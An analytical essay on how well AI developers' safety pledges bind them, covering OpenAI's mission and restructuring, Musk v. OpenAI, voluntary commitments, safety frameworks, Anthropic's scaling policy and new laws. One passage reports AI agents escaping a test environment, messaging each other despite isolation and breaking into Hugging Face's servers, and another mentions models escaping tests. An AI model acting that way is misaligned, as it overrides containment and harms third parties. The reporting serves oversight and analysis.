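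OpenAI said in its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2023 that its mission was to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In its return for 2024, which Altman signed on 17 November 2025, OpenAI said only that its mission was "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity".

| Forms for | Main aim | Words about safety | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
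|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2020 | "advance digital intelligence" in the way most likely to benefit humanity | "help the world build safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that "benefits humanity" | "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" | Yes |
| 2022–2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | The same as in 2021, plus "safely" | Yes |
| 2024 | Ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | None | No |

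Some reports overstated how long OpenAI's mission statement had included the word "safely". Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reported that the word had been in every earlier filing, but the texts printed in the article contain it only from 2022. Those texts also show five changes, not six, because there are only six versions. Every form before the one for 2024 did, however, mention safety in some way.

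The apparently new wording is older than "safely". In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", and mentioned "safe and beneficial AGI" only in the next sentence, as what it would try to build to achieve this. By April 2024, OpenAI was using almost the same two sentences on its website. For several years, the company had one mission statement for the public and another for the IRS. The form for 2024 brought the two closer together but left out the Charter's second sentence.

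OpenAI still referred to safety elsewhere in the form. In the section on its 2024 activities, it mentioned the importance of building AI "that safely benefits humanity", nearly the same words it had removed from the mission line. It also described a new Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company develops and releases its models.

Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that the words and the approach changed "to serve the same goal". In October 2024, a spokesperson had similarly told AP that the mission had remained constant. AP's *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company* reports that when OpenAI applied for its tax exemption in 2016, it told the IRS that it did not plan any joint ventures with for-profit organisations, or any role in developing commercial products. It later did both. Those were statements of its plans at the time and not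 promises, but they were clear enough to show that OpenAI had departed from them, whereas a mission to benefit humanity could stay the same throughout.

### What Delaware and California obtained

By 2024 OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a large business, and it wanted to reorganise so that investors could own ordinary shares without a limit on their profits. Its first plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it has its headquarters, had the power to object.

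According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the state's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of a nonprofit, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity". The attorney general can therefore complain on behalf of people who would struggle to do so themselves. A promise to everyone is usually unenforceable, because everyone cannot bring a case together and a court would probably tell any one person that the promise gave them no personal right to sue.

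OpenAI completed the reorganisation in October 2025. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which has to consider the public interest as well as its shareholders. Both have the same mission. Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who studies nonprofit accountability, reports that the foundation owns about 26 per cent of the company and Microsoft about 27 per cent. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them, so Ebrahim confuses ownership with control when he argues that the nonprofit has in effect given up nearly three-quarters of its control.

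The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out the terms on safety, and the Delaware statement repeats most of them. When the company's directors deal with "safety and security issues", they may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation, and the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot be a director of the company. The committee can stop a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it.

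These terms provide much of the oversight and enforcement that a slogan lacks. The company must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and its senior staff must be available to meet California officials every quarter. Before the foundation lets the company change its mission, it must give 21 days' notice, and the attorney general can hire experts at the foundation's expense to examine the change. A San Francisco court settles disputes. Neither side can end the agreement without the other's written consent.

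The agreement also includes the phrase "safe and beneficial AGI" indirectly, by requiring OpenAI Group to publish the 2018 Charter, which contains the phrase and the promise to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI. The Delaware statement adds that the company will use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. But the California agreement does not expressly forbid OpenAI from editing the Charter, and the 21 days' notice covers only changes to the company's legal mission, not to the Charter.

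"Safety and security issues" is itself a vague phrase. Suppose OpenAI could add age checks to a chatbot, but only by delaying it for a month and losing $50 million in sales. The directors must ignore the shareholders' interest in that money if this is a safety issue, but can consider it if this is an ordinary product decision. The agreement does not define the difference, so the directors will usually be the first to decide which it is. They could also argue that the money would pay for research that benefits humanity, which would give even a director who thought only of the mission a reason to care about it. A court could reject that argument, but only after the attorney general had found out about it.

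The terms received mixed reviews. In Fortune (2025), Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said he had secured concessions to ensure that "safety will be prioritized". Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), because he saw no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had opposed the plan, said in its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) that the result was contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but substantially better than the original proposal. Ebrahim was bothered that all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board, so they would mostly be supervising themselves.

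### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, sued as a private citizen to enforce its mission. He had given it about $38 million, according to Piedmont Exedra's *The jury leaves us hanging*, or about $44 million, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. He argued that his gifts created a charitable trust, a legal duty to use the money for a public purpose, and that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, broke that trust and enriched themselves by turning the project into a profitable business. He also accused Microsoft of helping them.

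Musk wanted the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure and transfer $150 billion to a charitable trust, according to Fortune (2026), though other reports put the figure at $134 billion. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), OpenAI also argued that Musk had known this and had sued because he could not control the company. Its lawyers said his donations had come without conditions.

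The case was decided on the time limit for suing rather than on any of these arguments. The limit for breach of a charitable trust was three years, and Musk had brought his federal lawsuit on 5 August 2024. The American Bazaar lists a cutoff date for each claim, and Musk was too late if the harm had occurred before it.

| Claim | Against | Too late if the harm came before | Jury's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
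| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman and the OpenAI Foundation | 5 August 2021 | Too late |
| Unjust enrichment | The same three and OpenAI Group | 5 August 2022 | Too late |
| Helping with the breach of trust | Microsoft | 14 November 2021 | Not reached |

The two sides therefore argued about when the alleged breach happened. Daily Journal reports that Musk dated it to 2023, when Microsoft invested $10 billion and OpenAI removed the limit on investors' profits. Until then, he said, the breach was incomplete, or at least he did not know about it. OpenAI pointed out that his direct donations had stopped in 2017 and that it had set up its for-profit business in 2019. Before the trial, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers twice refused to dismiss the case on this ground because she thought the dates were a question of fact for the jury.

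After a three-week trial in Oakland, nine jurors took less than two hours on 18 May 2026 to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it immediately and dismissed the claims. Michigan Public (2026) quotes her as saying that a substantial amount of evidence supported the verdict. A written ruling was expected to follow (Law360, *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*).

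Under the verdict form, which Chakraborty describes in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, jurors had to skip the remaining questions if they found both main claims too late. So they never decided whether OpenAI had broken its mission, or whether Musk's donations had bound it to one. Both sides' lead lawyers acknowledged afterwards that the question was still open. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, because he thought the ruling would encourage people "to loot charities", according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. His lawyer planned to ask for permission to appeal before the court dealt with the rest of the lawsuit, since the trial had covered only three of Musk's dozens of claims. An appeal would probably address the time limit first, and the mission only if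 Musk won that argument.

The case also suggests that general words protect a company by making it hard to tell when it broke its promise. If a company promises to publish its test results by 1 March and doesn't, the breach is clear on 2 March, but there is no such date when a company gradually becomes less devoted to humanity. A donor who sues after the first worrying change may hear that nothing has gone wrong yet. If the donor waits until the change is unmistakable, the company can answer that the trouble started years ago, so the suit is too late. Musk lost because he sued too late, even though he had plenty of lawyers and had once sat on OpenAI's board.

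Even a verdict on the mission might have done little to define "safe". Musk's claims were mostly about money and the nonprofit structure. Gonzalez Rogers also refused to let Stuart Russell, a prominent AI safety researcher, tell the jury that advanced AI might drive humanity extinct, because she thought it would prejudice them. The jurors could have ruled either way on whether OpenAI's founders had misused a charity without deciding whether the company's models were safe.

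### How the states' terms have worked so far

The trial produced some evidence about the terms that Delaware and California had agreed. Kolter testified that his committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that its requests for more information had delayed others. Not For Private Gain (2026), which reviewed OpenAI's compliance in September, reports that he also said nobody had pushed back.

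These delays are some evidence that the terms constrained OpenAI. But OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, well before the states' agreement, and might have delayed the models even without a committee. Kolter's evidence also does not establish when the delays took place or how long they lasted. Waiting two days for a missing report would cost the company little, whereas spending two months fixing a dangerous model while a rival took its customers could cost a great deal.

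A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that AI agents running on its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June, but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. The company repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.

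Resuming was surely a safety and security issue, so Not For Private Gain asks whether OpenAI considered only its mission, as the agreement requires, and whether the committee knew about the earlier warnings. Neither answer is public. The agreement's wording may also matter, because the duty to ignore shareholders' interests applies to directors. If an engineer restarts a test and no director hears about it, the company may have made a bad safety decision without any director breaking that duty. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation of the incident.

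Not For Private Gain also found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff, although its members are part-time directors and the foundation has hired several people to help it give money away. OpenAI has not publicly explained what it counts as a safety and security issue. The agreement also has a term that is much easier to check, which required a second foundation director, besides Kolter, to sit only on the foundation's board within a year of the reorganisation. In September 2026, with about a month left, OpenAI had not named one. It had appointed two new directors but put both on both boards.

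### Whether it mattered that OpenAI dropped "safely"

The deletion may mean that "safely" had constrained OpenAI to some degree. OpenAI removed the word from its mission line while it was becoming a more conventional business, and a company has little reason to remove a word that doesn't restrict it. Ebrahim, who noticed the change, thinks it signals that OpenAI now puts profit ahead of safety. He argues that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither mission mentions it.

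The argument has some weaknesses. Altman signed the form three weeks after OpenAI had promised California that its directors would put the mission before profit on safety issues, which would have been an odd time to try to drop safety from the mission. The agreement also defines the mission by the foundation's certificate of incorporation, its founding legal document, and not by its tax form. Delaware officials' description of that mission contains the words "including through the safe development and distribution" of AGI, so they at least seem to think safety is still part of it. The rest of the form also still mentions safety, which OpenAI would presumably have removed if it had wanted to hide its interest in safety from the IRS.

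On the other reading, OpenAI could drop the word because it had never constrained the company much. Hardly anyone noticed the change for about three months. SoftBank, a Japanese investor, completed a $41 billion investment in OpenAI around the end of 2025, and OpenAI's value rose from just over $500 billion in February 2026 to $852 billion in May. Investors probably cared more about its products than about one line of a tax form. Ebrahim blamed both attorneys general for letting the change happen, which also suggests that OpenAI faced no obvious consequences for it.

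The second reading fits the evidence better, at least for the word on the form, because a word the company could withdraw so easily could not have restrained it much. But the simplest explanation for the deletion is an ordinary edit. OpenAI seems to have replaced a long paragraph with the sentence it had used in public since 2018, which removed "safely" along with the rest of the old wording.

The same edit removed "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", a phrase that received less attention but may have mattered more. People can argue indefinitely about whether a chatbot benefits humanity safely, so OpenAI could have kept "safely" on the form without much embarrassment. The words about money had become difficult to defend, because in late 2024 investors gave the company money that would become debt unless it restructured.

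Altman could remove the word "safely" by signing a new tax form, but OpenAI cannot drop all its safety commitments that easily. It would need California's written consent to end the agreement that lets Kolter's committee stop a release.

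## Whether specific safety pledges bind better than general ones

If vague wording lets developers escape their promises, they should keep precise promises more often than vague ones. AI companies have made enough of both since 2023 for a rough test. They have also rewritten some of the precise ones, which shows what a company does when a clear promise starts to look burdensome.

### What companies did after promising the White House

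In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the Biden White House. Eight more signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. The commitments carried no penalties, and the White House did not arrange for anyone to check whether the companies kept them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked compliance themselves by turning the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the White House's own wording. These included whether a company takes steps to protect children, and whether it includes AI in its existing "bug bounty" programme, which pays outsiders to report faults. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers separately answered the questions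 for every company, giving 480 answers each, and agreed on 76 per cent of them. The whole group then discussed the rest.

The companies averaged 53 per cent. OpenAI scored 83 per cent, Anthropic 80 and Apple 13. Wang and colleagues did not rank the commitments by vagueness, but readers can compare each commitment's wording with its average score. The middle column below is a rough judgement.

| Commitment | Wording | Average score |
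|---|---|---|
| Mark AI-made sound and pictures | Fairly specific | 92% |
| Report what models can and cannot do | Fairly specific | 64% |
| Study risks to society, protect privacy and children | Vague | 55% |
| Share information about dangers | Mixed | 53% |
| Have testers attack new models | Fairly specific | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | Vague | 35% |
| Pay outsiders to report faults | Fairly specific | 34% |
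| Protect model weights from theft | Fairly specific | 23% |

The five fairly specific commitments average 50 per cent and the two vague ones average 45. This small advantage comes from the first row, where half the companies got most of their credit without doing anything because they make no sound or picture models. Without that row, the specific commitments average 39 per cent.

So there is no sign here that companies kept specific promises more often than vague ones. But the comparison favours the vague ones, because it is easier to find something that counts as keeping them. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also doing something that worked against the pledge. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents anyone from detecting some child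 abuse. Twelve of the 16 companies got a point for advancing AI safety research, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that their testers had covered every danger on the White House's list.

The lowest average score, for protecting model weights, is also the least certain. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, and the difference depends entirely on whether Palantir, a data company, gets full marks or none. Some signatories hardly develop models, so they had little to protect. Others may have good security but keep the details private to avoid helping thieves.

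Which company made the promise seems to have mattered more than how the White House had worded it. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for safety, averaged 74 per cent, and the other ten averaged 41. What the company stood to gain probably mattered too. All 16 reported what their models could do, which they also do to sell them, but only two could show that they shared non-public information about risks with the government.

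None of this shows that the promises changed anyone's behaviour. A company could score 80 per cent by describing what it was already doing. Wang and colleagues want future signatories to explain what they changed because they signed.

### Keeping a precise promise with a vague document

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, twenty companies promised to publish safety frameworks. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), they also promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not stay below them. The promise to publish is easy to check, yet by late 2025 eight of the twenty companies had not published a framework.

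The other twelve companies published the documents they had promised, but these are mostly vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 per cent and Cohere lowest at 8 per cent, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that copied its competitors' best passage on each criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so most of them could have written considerably firmer documents without devising anything new.

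The frameworks are weakest at defining how much risk is too much. The companies had promised in Seoul to set thresholds, but every company scored below 25 per cent on this, usually because it wrote that it would avoid "severe" or "unacceptable" harm without explaining what would count. Many frameworks say that the company "may consider" a pause. OpenAI's leaves the final decision to its leadership, "including accepting residual risks".

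These scores measure what companies wrote, so a careful company with a badly written framework would score lower than a careless one with a well-written framework. Stelling and colleagues accept this. They also work for SaferAI, which helped write one of the better-scoring frameworks, that of the Emirati company G42. And it may be unfair to expect a three-year-old field to match the rules for nuclear reactors. Still, most of these documents would give an outsider little basis for judging whether a company had kept to its framework.

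Two companies revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were studying them, and both loosened the language.

| Company | Subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | Telling the police about a threat | Would notify them "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| xAI | Outside testers | Would test the safeguards | "may" receive fuller versions of published documents |
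| Google DeepMind | Safety arguments for a released model | "will be updated" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
| Google DeepMind | When a model speeds up AI research too much | "e.g. 2x" the rate of 2020–2024 | Faster than "historical rates" |

A Google DeepMind model that doubled the pace of AI research would have reached the threshold under the earlier wording. Under the later wording, the company would first have to choose which historical rates to compare that pace with.

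The timing of xAI's changes is more suspicious. Its draft framework set numerical limits on dangerous abilities. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's limits in tests of hacking ability, and in August it published a final version without those limits. xAI may have had a good reason, such as discovering that the tests were poor. But neither company published a clear justification for its changes, so readers cannot tell whether they had learned something or just wanted fewer constraints.

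### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic made the industry's best-known specific pledge. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, tied its safeguards to what its models could do. If a model became able to help people make biological weapons, for instance, the company would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety work fell behind. The 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still allowed the company to deploy a model past a threshold only once the required safeguards were in place.

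This pledge probably did change what Anthropic built. Anthropic (2026) says it developed filters for weapons-related questions and answers to comply with the pledge. It says it was often unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold but added the safeguards anyway. Anthropic began using the stronger safeguards in May 2025. This is the company's own account, and it might have built the filters without any policy, but a launch team plausibly works faster on something that can block the launch.

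Anthropic has also made some small retreats. In 2024 it admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The delay would not have broken a pledge to test "regularly". Anthropic then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. That reason is plausible, but the change also suited the company. In the same month that it switched on the stronger safeguards, it edited a footnote so that its security standard no longer had to stop sophisticated thieves among its own staff.

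The large retreat came on 24 February 2026, when the third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the demanding safeguards are now recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic writes of these, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

Anthropic gave three main reasons. First, its models' risks are hard to measure. The models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic can no longer argue that they are clearly harmless, but passing does not prove that they are dangerous. A long laboratory trial did not settle the matter, partly because stronger models had come out by the time it ended. Second, governments had moved more slowly than Anthropic hoped. Third, some of the safeguards it had expected to need may be impossible for any single company to achieve.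 It cites a RAND report's statement that security against the most capable states is "currently not possible".

Anthropic adds that it could have kept the old structure and defined the later safeguards so loosely that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. It deserves some credit for stating publicly what it was giving up, since critics of "sustainable development" complained about people keeping a promise's wording while removing its substance. Stelling and colleagues also contrast this openness with the unexplained changes at xAI and Google DeepMind.

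The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered such commitments by any lab worthless. But a critic had already argued in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* that the policy did not strictly require a pause, and did not expect Anthropic to pause in practice. The old text partly supports this, since it said Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if a competitor went ahead without equivalent safeguards. Because Anthropic had promised less in 2023 than many people believed, it gave up less in 2026 than the headlines suggested.

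In place of the pause, Anthropic promised things that are easier to do and to check. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. The first came out in February 2026, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) followed in August. It also sets itself dated goals, which it calls public goals rather than hard commitments. One, due by 1 January 2027, was to find ways around its own biological-weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it finished on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

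That pledge was specific, and Anthropic kept it, by its own assessment. But the company had chosen a goal that it was moderately confident of reaching and that did not require it to hold back a product. Its promise to pause was also specific, but it withdrew that promise before facing the full consequences of keeping it.

### Whether stopping alone helps anyone

The rewrite rests on the developers' familiar argument that somebody will build powerful AI whatever they do. Anthropic writes that if one company stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

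Suppose, for illustration, that five developers each create an independent 2 per cent chance of disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 9.6 per cent. If one developer stops and nothing else changes, it falls to about 7.8 per cent, so stopping alone reduces the risk but leaves most of it in place.

| What happens to the other four | Each one's chance of disaster | Overall chance |
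|---|---|---|
| Nobody stops | 2% (five developers) | 9.6% |
| One stops and the rest carry on as before | 2% | 7.8% |
| One stops and the rest become more careless | 2.6% | 10.0% |
| One stops and the rest become more careful | 1.5% | 5.9% |

The argument against stopping therefore depends on the third case. The other four companies would each have to become about a quarter more dangerous, perhaps because they no longer had the fifth company's safety research to copy or its reputation to compete with. This could happen, but it is not obvious that it would, since a developer that leaves the race also removes some of the pressure on the rest. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

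Anthropic once hoped for the fourth case, thinking that publicly reporting that it had reached a dangerous threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. By 2026 it had concluded that this had mostly not worked, because the evidence at the thresholds was too ambiguous to persuade anyone. That is a real finding, and it would be odd to hold a company to a plan whose main assumption had failed.

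Everybody knew in 2023 that rivals might carry on, and a promise to pause mattered because pausing would set the company back if they did. If the company may drop the promise once a competitor is ready to overtake it, the promise protects people only in the situations where they need it least. Anthropic's board seems to have understood what it was giving up. One member wrote that the new approach was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Ulysses had his sailors tie him so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

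*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. The company no longer had a promise that required this. In April it had only added a sentence saying that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit.

Anthropic was apparently willing to give up sales for safety without a binding pledge, which suggests that its general aims have some influence on the people who run it. But it paused only the release of models, not their training, which the 2023 policy had mentioned, and Amodei still calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Anthropic can also resume releases at any time. It will take some months to learn how much the pause costs and whether it outlasts the first strong release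 by a competitor.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's 2018 Charter promises to "stop competing with and start assisting" a careful project that comes close to building AGI first. It gives an example of a trigger, a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but the promise is still imprecise. The details are left to case-by-case agreements, and OpenAI decides whether a rival shares its values, is careful and is close enough to success.

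The clause is untested, since OpenAI does not seem to have announced that a rival met the conditions. In 2018 OpenAI gave up nothing by adopting it, because no AI company had much to sell. By September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, while Anthropic was describing to prospective shareholders a path to more than $2 trillion, according to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. An OpenAI chief executive who announced that the company would help Anthropic would face objections from investors.

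In April 2025 OpenAI added a different clause about rivals to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements." It set four conditions: it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, determine that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

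The two clauses push in opposite directions, though they don't contradict each other because they cover different kinds of rival. The 2018 clause made a careful competitor's progress a reason for OpenAI to slow down, while the 2025 clause made a careless competitor's progress a possible reason for OpenAI to relax its own safety requirements.

There is a decent case for the newer clause. If a careless company has already released a model that helps people make a poison, OpenAI protects nobody by spending a year preventing its own model from doing the same. Safeguards also annoy honest users, who would move to the careless company. The danger is that every developer reasons this way. Google DeepMind's later framework allows it to consider how little risk a model adds beyond that of competitors' models. Suppose two developers each permit themselves 10 per cent more risk than the other's latest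 model. After ten releases, the permitted risk is 2.6 times the starting level, although both developers could truthfully say at every step that they had added only a little.

OpenAI's condition that it must stay more protective than the rival would prevent this slide if OpenAI applied it honestly, because two companies with that rule cannot take turns undercutting each other. But both could still lower their safeguards to just above the level of a third company that has no such rule.

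Anthropic's third policy also depends on rivals, and shows how hard such promises are to write. Anthropic will delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, but only until it no longer believes its lead is significant. It will also delay if that is necessary to match its competitors' safety, provided it has strong evidence that all of them are being careful. The policy does not oblige it to delay if several companies are level and at least one of them is careless, which seems the most likely situation. Anthropic itself judges which situation it is in, and admits that it will often lack enough information to do so.

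### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a short voluntary accord. Several of the companies had just disclosed that their models had escaped test environments or broken into other people's systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control that each company should set up under the accord.

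| Layer | Its job | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Watch what models can do and whether they behave, in training and in use, and stop them hacking into other systems | The company |
| Internal checking team | Confirm that the controls work and that people fix the problems they find | The company's staff |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | A firm that the company hires |
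| Board committee | Receive reports from everyone above and make sure that problems are fixed | The company's independent directors |

Banks and power stations use layers like these because an engineer who wants to ignore a warning then has to get past a checker, an auditor and a director, any of whom might object. The accord is also more specific than "safe and beneficial AI", since an outsider can ask whether an auditor exists. If all six companies do what it describes, outsiders with a professional reputation to lose will look at the controls of most of the leading American developers.

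But everyone in the right-hand column works for the company or its board, or depends on the company for a fee. The accord creates no legal requirements, and no public official is responsible for deciding whether a company has broken it. Trump told reporters that it was "morally binding" and that the companies should police themselves. A moral obligation has some force, and a pledge signed at a table with the president is more embarrassing to disown than a line on a website. But a company that breaks this promise will face only the embarrassment its critics can cause. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that, on the same day, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

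The layers also set out who should check the controls, but not how good the controls must be. An auditor can confirm that a company watches for dangerous behaviour once a week, but has to decide alone whether that is enough. The companies agreed to meet regularly to work out standards, and in December the White House set dates. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December, and that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

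These deadlines turn part of the accord into a pledge that anyone can check on New Year's Day. But the companies must hire their auditors a month before they know the minimum standards those auditors might apply. A company could also meet the first deadline by signing a contract with a small firm that has never examined an AI model. As with the frameworks promised in Seoul, people will be able to check whether the companies produced something by the deadline, but its quality will still be open to dispute.

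In August the US government agreed on a separate voluntary arrangement that lets it review the most capable models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the public would not see the arrangement's terms for the time being. Officials who know the terms can complain if a company ignores them, but voters and journalists can't.

Basu quotes Amodei calling the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The text allows for both views, since it says that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. It is hard to guess whether the accord makes legislation more likely, because it gives Congress a list of measures that six companies have already accepted but also a reason to wait.

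### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

Perhaps the clearest success of the specific pledges is that some governments have attached penalties to the frameworks that companies began writing voluntarily. Anthropic's 2023 policy encouraged similar ones at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which gave legislators examples to copy. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that these documents became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

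| Law | What developers must do | What backs it up |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Publish a framework and report serious incidents within 15 days | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Publish a framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois's SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar duties | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
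| EU AI Act, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Control serious risks, which a developer can show by following a code of practice | Inspections, limits on sales, and fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The details on New York come from *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), those on Illinois from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (the law firm Morrison Foerster, July 2026), and those on the European penalties from The Next Web (August 2026).

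For a developer with a turnover of $20 billion, the maximum European fine is $600 million, or 600 times the Californian fine for one violation. In the earlier model of deterrence, a company expects to earn an extra $100 million from an early release. A fine of $1 million would not deter it, even if the fine were certain. The company might still worry about bad publicity, or about how a judge would view the violation if somebody were later hurt.

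SB 53 punishes a company for breaking its own framework, which gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Suppose two developers both finish their tests three days late, as Anthropic did in 2024. California could fine a developer whose framework promised tests every three months, but one that promised to test "at appropriate intervals" would probably have broken nothing. The law on puffery also rewards vague language.

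A developer can also rewrite its framework, even to drop a threshold. California's SB 53 requires it to publish the new version with a justification within 30 days of a significant change, so it could no longer drop a threshold silently, as xAI did. The law gives company lawyers another reason to prefer "may" to "will", but it can't fully explain the shift between them, because xAI and Google DeepMind made their revisions before it took effect.

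Legislators can limit this by listing what a framework has to cover. California requires developers to explain in their frameworks how they decide whether a model has reached a dangerous threshold, so a general statement of good intentions would not comply. But most of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored do mention thresholds, and describe them in words like "severe". Stelling and colleagues also report that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. A court could give "severe" a meaning that binds the company, as courts do with "reasonable care", but only if someone brought a case.

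The Illinois audits could help, but they could also repeat the problem. If an auditor only checks whether a company followed its own framework, a company that promised little will pass easily. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of this kind, which covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The audits would be much harder to pass if auditors could also find the framework itself inadequate.

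European officials come closest to having that power. A company that signs the code of practice must give them a framework that meets the code's criteria, and they can examine the model as well as the framework. Vague wording protects a developer less when officials can ask to see the tests, and their judgement then matters more than the company's. These powers are only a few months old, and the officials have yet to show how they will use them.

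A company can also keep its ambitious promises out of the document the law requires. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for laws such as SB 53, and says this keeps its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the measures it considers most important. Stelling and colleagues judged the voluntary policy in force at the time to be more comprehensive than the compliance framework. If Anthropic breaks a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, California may have no framework violation to punish.

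That is partly an escape for companies, but there is some merit in letting them aim higher in public than the law requires. If California could have fined Anthropic for missing its January target for attacking its own filters, the company would probably have chosen an easier target or a later date.
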